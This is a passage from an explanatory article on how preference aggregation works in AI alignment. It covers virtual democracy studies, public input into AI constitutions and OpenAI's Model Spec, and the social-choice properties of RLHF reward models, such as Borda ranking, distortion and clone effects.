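| Comparisons per person | 40–50, and more for those who retrained | About 14 | 28 |
| Models | One per person | One per person, then averaged | One for everybody |
| Proposed use | Advise a dispatcher | Choose for a car when law and engineering give no answer | Break ties between equally large sets of transplants |

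*Generative Social Choice* (2023) groups all three under the name *virtual democracy*, which means predicting people's preferences and combining the predictions. The label fits the kidney study loosely, since that study doesn't model individuals or hold a vote. Freedman and colleagues advise against using their scores in a real exchange. They would first want patients, doctors and policymakers involved, and expert advice on questions such as the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission.

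### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's weights doesn't give everyone a proportionate say. They picture each person's weights as an arrow. The arrows of two people with the same priorities point in the same direction, and those of two people with opposite priorities are 180 degrees apart. If the differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, two people whose arrows are 90 degrees apart disagree about half of all pairs of options.

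The table applies their formula to a minority that makes up 30% of the population, with everyone reporting honestly. The last column shows an alternative, the *angular mean*, which averages the directions of the arrows instead of their weights.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins under averaging | Disputes it wins under the angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|
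| 90° | 50% | 26% | 30% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 30% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 30% |

Averaging therefore gives the minority less the more it disagrees with the majority, and nothing if the two groups want exactly opposite things. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes the angular mean as a remedy. It proves that, under a similar assumption about the options, the angular mean's choices match those of any group of like-minded voters on at least that group's share of all pairs in the long run.

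They also compared five rules, including ordinary averaging and Borda, on real data, including data from the food rescue study and the Moral Machine. On the original data, people agreed so much that all the rules were proportionate. The rules' results differed only when the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement. On those subsets, the angular mean did clearly better than averaging and often better than Borda, but a variant of Borda that adjusts its ranking for each batch of options did best.

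At 412 Food Rescue, then, the choice of voting rule probably mattered less than the broad agreement among the people who volunteered. Distance was among the top three factors in every group's models, and everybody favoured recipients in poorer areas. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs testing where opinions are polarised.

### Does a model's vote count as a person's consent?

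A model can correctly predict someone's choice without that person having agreed to let it vote for them. Similarly, a shop isn't entitled to charge a customer's card just because it can predict exactly what they would buy.

WeBuildAI answers this objection better than most systems could. Participants knew what the models were for, and 15 of them inspected two versions, saw where each went wrong and chose one. This is much like giving a representative written instructions. But the other eight participants, including four of the six donors, left before that session. The software still counted their models in the simulated vote, where they had about a fifth of the total votes. Their models were about 82% accurate on held-back answers, but accuracy is irrelevant if the objection is about permission.

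Permission can also go out of date, because someone who supported long trips in 2018 may change their mind after driving a few dozen of them. Lee and colleagues planned to explore an open version in which people could join and update their models at any time, which would help if people used it.

The Moral Machine has a much weaker claim to its participants' consent. Its original purpose was to study how people decide whom a car should hit, and someone who clicked through 13 dilemmas out of curiosity hasn't obviously agreed to help make that decision for real cars. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises the move from describing people's preferences to automating decisions with them.

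Even if every voter consented, people who had no vote would also have to live with the result, such as pedestrians who never visited the website and the people who eat the food that 412 Food Rescue delivers. Their position differs from that of people who voted against the winner of an election, who are bound by the result but at least had a vote.

A decision people have agreed to may still be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues describe their system's decisions as "credible", and *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) replies that a credible decision isn't necessarily an ethical one. It adds that designers already make an ethical choice when they leave race out of the options. Noothigattu and colleagues partly agree. They doubt whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and they see the vote as a fallback for cases that legal or ethical principles don't settle.

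The strength of the objection depends on what the system replaces. At 412 Food Rescue, the alternative was a dispatcher who chose alone, with no more consent from volunteers or recipients than the models have. The objection is a good reason not to treat the models' ranking as the community's decision, but it does little to show that a dispatcher shouldn't consult the ranking.

The same distinction applies to newer systems. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) reports training six language models on volunteers' choices between policy proposals. Combining a random sample of people with the models' predictions estimated the whole population's preferences more accurately than the sample alone. This is useful for polling, where the results aren't binding. Using such models to cast votes would need much more justification, and a language model would be harder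 for people to check than a graph of eight factors.

### What a participant could gain by misreporting

The Borda rule is not strategyproof. In the earlier example, Middle won although the staff preferred Near. Suppose two of the three staff members falsely rank Middle last. Middle drops to 99 points and Far rises to 98, so Near wins with 103. If the third staff member does the same, Middle falls to 84 and Far wins with 113, the result all three wanted least. The tactic works only if the staff know roughly how everyone else will vote and not too many of them use it.

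Lee and colleagues argue that it is virtually impossible to profit from lying about one's preferences in WeBuildAI. Participants build a model that will rank different recipients in many unpredictable decisions, rather than voting on individual donations, so a lie that helps them in one decision may hurt them in a later one. Exaggeration doesn't help either, because multiplying all of a model's weights by ten leaves its rankings unchanged.

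This is convincing for donors and volunteers, but less so for recipients. A food pantry doesn't need to predict the next donation, because it knows its own size and the poverty rate of its neighbourhood. If it is large and serves a fairly well-off area, it can claim to care a lot about size and very little about poverty, and its model will rank it highly almost every time. One recipient has only 3% of the votes, so moving from the middle of its own model's ranking to the top would add just 1.5% of the maximum score. That could still be enough to reach the dispatcher's top twelve if many recipients have similar scores. The gain would shrink as the pantry received more food, because other people's models give a higher rank to recipients that haven't had a donation recently.

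There is no evidence that anyone tried this, but the participants built their models before the models affected where any food went. Lee and colleagues agree that the question needs testing in real use. 412 Food Rescue could also check whether a recipient's model ranks that recipient much higher than the other models do.

Averaging has a worse problem when groups vote strategically. If a 30% minority's arrow is at 90 degrees to the majority's, the majority can report priorities about 25 degrees further from the minority's than its real ones. The average then matches the majority's real priorities exactly, and the minority wins no disputes. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable outcome, in which neither could do better by changing its report. They add that switching to Borda doesn't necessarily prevent strategic voting.

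One rule they discuss, which picks a person at random and follows that person's preferences, is both proportionate and strategyproof. For a single important decision, this leaves too much to luck. 412 Food Rescue could draw a new person for each donation, so the luck would even out, but the rule would do nothing to stop selfish participants. A pantry with 3% of the votes would decide about 53 of the 1,760 donations in the replay. If it wanted food for itself, it could honestly say so and take as many of those 53 as it could accept, whereas the median recipient in the models' vote got four.

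## Public input into the rules and data of AI models

The 23 people who built models for 412 Food Rescue knew what kind of decision their models would influence. A company that trains a language model has to set rules for conversations it can't foresee, with users all over the world. The company's own staff usually write these rules, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both experimented with asking the public for input.

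Written rules can replace some of the human judgements in RLHF. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. The language model produces two answers to a prompt, an AI model picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices train the reward model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate a list of principles much more easily than thousands of choices by crowdworkers.

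### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had members of the public write a constitution and then trained a model on it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they did it.

They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, matching the population on age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match on race, because the company's tools didn't track it. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because in a pilot such people had given unusable answers.

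Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants normally had to vote on 30 statements before they could add one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution can't fulfil, such as keeping the model up to date with the news. This left 275 statements.

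The researchers chose among these using a form of bridging. Software sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one about twice as large as the other. Each statement's score, called *group-aware consensus*, is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other that does.

Suppose 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree with a statement. Its overall approval is about 88%, but its score is 0.98 × 0.70, or 0.69. A statement that 86% of each group agree with has lower overall approval but a higher score, 0.74.

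Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They chose this number mainly to keep the two constitutions comparable, and there was no principled reason to stop there. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement in the example would have passed but the first would not.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because either group could block a statement by giving it less than 72.3% approval. But only groups that the software detects can do this. If a minority makes up 5% of each group and all its members reject a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores 0.90.

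The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic's own constitution had 58, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). About half the concepts overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do instead of what it should avoid.

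Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, using the same random seed for both. The last two rows of the table come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the better answer. These results are given as Elo scores, the rating system from chess, with an existing Anthropic model set at 0.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
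|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, Elo | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, Elo | 0 | 22 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and only barely. With a gap of 22 points, raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time. It is also unclear which model the raters found safer, because Huang and colleagues call this score "harmlessness" in their text and "harmfulness" in their table.

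The clearest difference was in a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public model was less biased in all nine categories. Its improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the emphasis of its constitution.

On another test, which measured how well models reflect Americans' political opinions, the model trained on Americans' rules scored two to three percentage points lower than the other model for every group from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, having been trained on principles that required impartiality. People can reasonably want a model that doesn't share their politics, so this is a poor measure of whether the project succeeded. The public model was less evasive on factual questions.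 When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These differences are consistent with the two constitutions, but Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models follow individual principles. The public also had no say in what the model should do when its principles conflict, which is when a constitution matters most.

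Anthropic made limited use of the result. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a very different constitution, an extended explanation of how Claude should behave and why. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers, but no public panel. Anthropic has since reported a survey of 51,993 Americans, a far larger sample than the 2023 project had, but it measured attitudes to AI and didn't have respondents vote on proposed rules.

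### OpenAI's survey and the Model Spec

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English.

Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal answer, with four possible answers to each. Three answers reflected different views of how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers, explained their choices, rated prepared criteria for a good answer and wrote their own criteria. OpenAI didn't ask them to write rules or read the Spec.

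To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec's text. Its rankings agreed with the participants' rankings about 80% of the time. But OpenAI had previously trained this model on data about human preferences, which may explain some of the agreement, so the 80% is a weak measure of how well the written rules match public opinion. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

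OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model suggested new wording and tested whether it brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. Neither method included asking the participants whether they agreed with the proposals.

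The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, quotes one change that OpenAI adopted and describes two that it didn't.

| Subject | What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Clearer permission | Specified that the existing permission covers any topic, politician, party or campaign |
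| Political content tailored to particular people | Many wanted more of it | Declined, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share wanted it | Agreed in principle, but postponed it for more research and product work |

The adopted change is modest because the Spec already allowed general political persuasion. The October 2025 version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) contains the new wording and an example in which the model writes a critique of "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people. OpenAI may have included the example in response to the disagreement over pseudoscience.

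OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored persuasion. A participant who ranks four answers to one prompt can't see the effect of a campaign sending a different message to each of a million voters. The Spec applies the ban even when a user gives their age and family situation and asks the model to change their mind about a candidate. Otherwise, anyone could get a manipulative message by pretending to be its target.

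OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the erotica feature in October 2025, two months after the company had postponed it and amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT. By March 2026 OpenAI was retreating from the feature after technical problems in testing and a shift towards business customers, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026). Public support presumably changed little over this period, so commercial and technical considerations probably mattered more than public opinion.

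In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released a dataset built from the same survey. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collects about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, so that others can see why people preferred an answer as well as which one they chose. Some criteria contradict each other. For a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one says that the model should avoid religious commentary and another that it should explain the Islamic context. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which tends to favour the dominant view.

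The researchers score an answer with the full dataset by multiplying each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then adding up the results for the criteria that the answer meets. A criterion rated by 16 people therefore counts twice as much as one with the same average rating from a single person. Several people could rate a prepared criterion, but a criterion that a participant wrote had only one rating because participants never saw one another's criteria.

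In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's combined ranking better than individual preferences, putting about 75% of pairs in the right order.

### Recording who gave each judgement

Most of the older datasets used to train language models don't record who made each judgement, so nobody can check whether different groups wanted different things. Two newer datasets record this. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American populations. Participants talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice, and the researchers encouraged them to raise controversial ones. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, built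 the Community Alignment dataset at Meta with raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares both with an earlier Anthropic dataset.

| | Anthropic's earlier dataset | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
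| Links judgements to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |

In PRISM, the ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. Some of these shifts are probably noise, since even random samples of 100 people produced quite different rankings. The rankings also depended on the topic, and some models did well on controversial questions but poorly on ordinary ones.

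Kirk and colleagues then simulated panels that each chose one model for everybody. Small panels were more likely to pick a model that the population as a whole rated poorly. In the American data, panels of 100 men did worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people did better than representative panels for the population overall but worse for people who weren't white.

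No model suited everyone. Americans shown the most popular model's answer alongside answers from three random competitors would choose it 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Part of the variation in their choices comes from style and inconsistent ratings, so the 45% figure doesn't reliably show how much people's values differ.

Zhang and colleagues studied values more directly by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. For each of 20 everyday prompts, people chose among a standard answer from Meta's Llama model and others that the researchers had selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Opinions varied widely within every country, so giving each country its own model would still leave many people dissatisfied. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models, which all leaned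 towards secular values and self-expression in English. Only 41% of the human participants fell within the range of values in the models' answers.

This also limits what developers can learn from comparisons. If someone asks for help with grief and all four answers are secular, a religious rater can't show that they would have preferred a spiritual one. When a model generated four answers independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking it to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

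Zhang and colleagues tested how much more varied answers help when training models to favour particular values. Models trained on the usual kind of answers did hardly better than chance against the originals, while those trained on the more varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons. An AI model labelled the preferences and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a set of answers but adds no evidence about what people want. Community Alignment also uses the more varied method, but with human raters.

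### How much power participants have

For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. Most projects consulted people about specific details of a system but didn't let them make the key design decisions. The projects' researchers often wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Some used substitutes for the people affected, including algorithms, much as OpenAI used AI models to infer what participants would want from the Spec.

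The participants in these projects had signed up for paid surveys or data work. Huang and colleagues didn't expect their screening question to bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% might have failed the screening, and they may well want different rules. PRISM's participants all spoke English and, as Kirk and colleagues acknowledge, were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

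The usual remedy is *stratified sampling*, which divides the population into groups and recruits a set number of people from each. PRISM's simulated panels support this method, but it works poorly for small groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population gets 20 places on a panel of 1,000, and if half of them approve of a rule, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Recruiting 200 people from the group and giving each a tenth of the usual weight would reduce the margin to about 7 points without giving the group extra influence. Stratified sampling can't help groups that the organisers haven't thought of, or people outside the country who will also use the model.

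Even a representative panel can only answer the questions it is asked. Delgado and colleagues report that critics describe choosing among predefined options as "pseudo-participation". OpenAI's survey is open to this criticism, although participants could also write criteria. The criticism applies less to Collective Constitutional AI, since most of its statements came from the public, but its participants couldn't decide whether Anthropic should build the model, what it should cost or who should profit from it. Kirk and colleagues similarly call participation in their own dataset "thin", because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work usually don't share in the benefits.

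The most serious charge is that companies use participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. OpenAI describes greater legitimacy as a key goal of its survey. It reported that the public largely agreed with its rules. The company clarified a permission that already existed, but rejected or postponed the two larger changes that many people wanted. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that under Anthropic's 2026 constitution, the company's own instructions still take precedence over those of businesses and users.

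The charge is hard to prove, because a survey would also mostly confirm the existing rules if people simply agreed with them. Participants in the Polis votes agreed on a lot, and the shares voting "agree" and "disagree" on the median statement were 75 percentage points apart. OpenAI also published its data and the proposals it turned down, which would be odd if it only wanted to look democratic. A fairer criticism is that both companies could ignore the public whenever they disagreed with it.

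A company could answer that criticism by making a binding commitment before anyone votes. It would publish the rule for selecting statements and promise to adopt whatever passes, unless doing so would break the law or a stated safety limit. A weaker commitment would let the company reject any result but require it to give its reasons and let participants respond. Either way, participants should see the final wording, which OpenAI never showed to its participants.

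People would have much more reason to manipulate a binding vote than a survey that a company can ignore. If the Polis votes were spread evenly over the 275 statements, each statement received about 139 votes, of which about 49 came from the smaller group. About a dozen more hostile votes in that group could have blocked a statement that 95% of both groups supported. A binding process would therefore need far more voters per statement, and better checks on who they are, than a typical online survey.

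## What happens when judgements are pooled into one reward model

Even if a company recruits a representative panel and everyone on it answers honestly, the company still has to turn conflicting comparisons into one reward. Standard RLHF does this by fitting a single reward model to everyone's comparisons. This amounts to holding an election under an old voting rule, though developers rarely think of it that way.

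### The voting rule inside RLHF

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count whenever raters differ because of *hidden context*. This is the same rule that combined the stakeholders' models at 412 Food Rescue. Hidden context is anything that affects raters' choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, or whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the safer one.

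When raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by total wins, as a Borda count does. The fit sets the scores so that each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total. If A scores lower than B, A is predicted to do worse than B against every opponent, so A must have won fewer comparisons in total.

Suppose 100 raters compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Sixty of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A wins 120 comparisons, B wins 140 and C wins 40. B gets the highest reward, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If C had not been in the dataset, A would have come first.

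The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. In practice a pair of answers may get only one comparison, and the model has to infer most scores from similar answers, so the match with Borda is only approximate.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

Now take just two answers, and suppose we could measure each person's satisfaction with them on a scale from 0 to 1.

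| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of people | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

If raters always choose the answer they like better, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets a reward 0.41 higher than B's. A language model trained hard on that reward gives everyone A, so average satisfaction is 0.40 instead of 0.66. The comparisons don't record how much each person cared. A population in which the 60% felt strongly and the 40% hardly cared would produce the same data, so a better method of fitting the reward model wouldn't help.

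Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its raters come from wealthier families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly more convenient for most students but seriously harms the few who need the money.

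Inconsistent choices preserve some of the missing information about how strongly people prefer an answer, because people with a weak preference often choose the other one. Suppose everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model in which the gap between two scores is five times the gap in satisfaction. The majority then chooses A only 62% of the time, while the minority chooses B 98% of the time, so B wins 62% of all comparisons. With a multiplier of 17, people choose the answer they prefer so consistently that A wins again.

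Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average satisfaction when disagreement is random noise with the same distribution for every answer. In general, however, no method can reliably recover the ranking by average satisfaction from comparisons alone. It's also unclear whether developers should want that ranking, because averaging assumes that a satisfaction score of 0.9 means the same for everyone. Averaging also gives extra influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

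### How far average satisfaction can fall

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by *distortion*, the best achievable average satisfaction divided by the average that a training method delivers. In the example it is 0.66 / 0.40, or 1.65. The paper studies the worst case for a single prompt with unlimited comparisons. Satisfaction again runs from 0 to 1, each rater's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on their own satisfaction, and β is the multiplier that was five in the example.

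If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β/2 × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

when there are many possible answers. The proof imagines a small minority who love one special answer and get nothing from the rest. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and a tiny amount from each of the others. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits 50–50. The data then contain no clue about which answer is special, although it has by far the highest average satisfaction.

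Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this best possible guarantee, while RLHF's guarantee is worse. Nash learning looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, instead of giving each answer a score.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's worst case | Upper limit on RLHF's worst case |
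|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The last column applies only if the language model can move any distance from its starting point. Developers normally limit that movement, and RLHF's worst case then grows exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which almost everyone loves answer C, likes A slightly and gets nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves only B. Nearly all comparisons involve C, which usually beats both A and B. B wins slightly more comparisons than A because of its few supporters, so it receives a higher reward than A. If the starting model almost never writes C and can't change much, training makes it favor B over A.

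This requires raters to compare answers very unlike those the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF can perform this badly when the starting model writes the compared answers, as is common. Their results are also limits on what can happen, so they don't measure how much satisfaction a typical chatbot loses.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward model should give it the higher score. Economists call this requirement Pareto optimality, and every standard voting rule meets it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proved that reward models can fail to meet it.

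They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and that each rater also ranks answers by such a sum. In this invented example, two thirds of the raters rank answers by the sum of detail and warmth, and the other third rank them only by how little detail they contain.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Score from two thirds of raters | Score from one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
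| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.93 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.41 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.23 |

Raters compare each pair among A, B and C 300 times, but they compare C with D only three times. Everyone prefers D to C. The best Bradley-Terry fit still gives C the higher reward, because it gives detail a weight of 0.41 and warmth only 0.11. The 900 disputed comparisons largely determine these weights, and the three unanimous ones are too few to shift them enough to put D ahead.

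I made the numbers of comparisons uneven to keep the example small. Ge and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen when every pair is compared equally often and every rater supplies a complete ranking. The fitted reward model can also fail *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires it to reproduce the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and some set of weights can produce it. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out an incorrect value in the proof, but the theorem still holds with the correct value.

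Reward models more complex than a weighted sum can also overrule a unanimous preference. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and limited weights. The proofs use answers placed specifically to cause this failure, so they don't show how often a large reward model fails on ordinary data.

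Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the problem to a limit on the total size of the weights. When raters disagree, large weights lead to confident predictions that are badly wrong for one side, so the fit keeps the weights small and assigns them to whichever differences are most common or largest in the data. For weighted sums, they could restore Pareto optimality by spreading comparisons evenly over all possible directions of difference and making every difference equally large, though majority consistency can still fail. No real dataset meets these conditions, but the result suggests that developers should choose pairs deliberately.

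Ge and colleagues instead change the rule. Their method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that some set of weights can put there without overruling a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most others by majority vote. It satisfies both requirements, but they didn't test it on data. Nasipuri and colleagues penalise the fit for each violation. On real annotators' judgements, this produced only 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry fit.

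### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scoring counts an answer's wins against all the others in the dataset, so adding a copy of one answer can change which answer comes first. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proved that standard reward fitting has this weakness.

Suppose raters compare three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. They prefer romance to food 80% of the time, romance to art 40% of the time, and art to food 55% of the time.

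| Description | Average win rate | After adding a near-copy of romance |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 60% | 56.7% |
| Art | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Food | 32.5% | 28.3% |

The copy ties with the original romance description and adds a second opponent that art usually beats, so art moves into first place even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by weighting each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Two near-copies then roughly split the weight that one alone would have had. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a close enough copy hardly changes the rewards if raters' opinions vary gradually between similar answers and every pair has plenty of comparisons. The method also requires someone to decide which answers count as possible.

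In their test, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of rater who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard method, but made little difference under the weighted one. The test doesn't show how common the problem is. But the Community Alignment researchers found that language models often write similar answers to the same prompt, so datasets probably contain many near-copies.

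### RLHF as issue-by-issue voting

The Borda result identifies the answer with the highest reward, but a language model can instead choose among answers at random, with higher-reward answers more likely. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, August 2026) analyses this case.

If each choice between two answers is treated as a separate issue, RLHF affects each person's satisfaction, on average, exactly as if the system picked one of the issue's raters at random and followed that rater's choice. When raters answer without noise, this becomes a form of issue-by-issue voting in which each side's share of the outcome equals its share of the votes. In the two-answer example, people get A 60% of the time and B 40%, for an average satisfaction of 0.50.

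This noise-free version is strategyproof, whereas under a Borda count people can gain by misreporting. The two results are compatible because they describe different ways of using the reward. The random-rater result requires the language model's odds of giving each answer to match the fitted comparison probabilities. If developers train the model to favour high rewards more strongly, the 60% rises towards 100% and the Borda result describes the model's behaviour better. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that people's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training.

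Following random raters can still produce arbitrarily poor average satisfaction when a few people care intensely and the rest lean slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't find such extreme cases in data on kidney allocation, food donations, the Moral Machine or Community Alignment. But among 2,387 Community Alignment annotators, RLHF and the rule that maximises average satisfaction each left some worse off than a coin toss between answers would have.

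### When a favourable comparison doesn't help

Even without conflict between raters, a single rater's comparison can have an odd effect on a language model. Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation. This method trains the model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

After a training step on a comparison, the preferred answer's score sometimes fell, and the rejected answer's score sometimes rose. Models without earlier instruction training tended to behave more as expected, but not reliably.

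The proven guarantee, pairwise monotonicity, covers only how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one. For example, a model might give the preferred answer 2% of the time and the rejected one 1% of the time before training, then 1.5% and 0.5% afterwards. The preferred answer is now three times as likely as the rejected one instead of twice, as the rater wanted, but the model gives it less often. The lost probability has gone to answers the rater never saw.

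Even this holds only when training has already reached a well-defined minimum of the loss and the new comparison has a very small weight. It offers little assurance to a rater who wants to see a particular kind of answer more often.

### Separate groups, the worst-off and predicted disagreement

The two-answer example shows how differently the possible remedies treat people.

| What people get | The 60% | The 40% | Average satisfaction |
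|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, the highest reward | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| A 60% of the time, as under random raters | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Always B, the best single answer on average | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| A 44% of the time, the best mix for the worst-off group | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A for the 60% and B for the 40% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 |

Giving each group its own answer works best here, but the system must know which group a user belongs to. Overlapping groups complicate this, since a user could belong to any of over a thousand combinations of just ten groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that avoids training a separate model for each combination. It keeps one mix of answers per group and blends the mixes of all the groups a user belongs to. The method matches the best possible distortion guarantee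 for every group at once, and does better still for groups whose members agree.

They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-served of six groups had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning for the whole population. Serving the coffees at random scored 1.12, so the worst-served group did better with random coffees than with Nash learning for the whole population. In a second test, an AI model played people with different backgrounds and rated six explanations of why the sky is blue. Distortion for the worst-served group fell from 1.36 to 1.07. Neither test involved training a language model on the comparisons.

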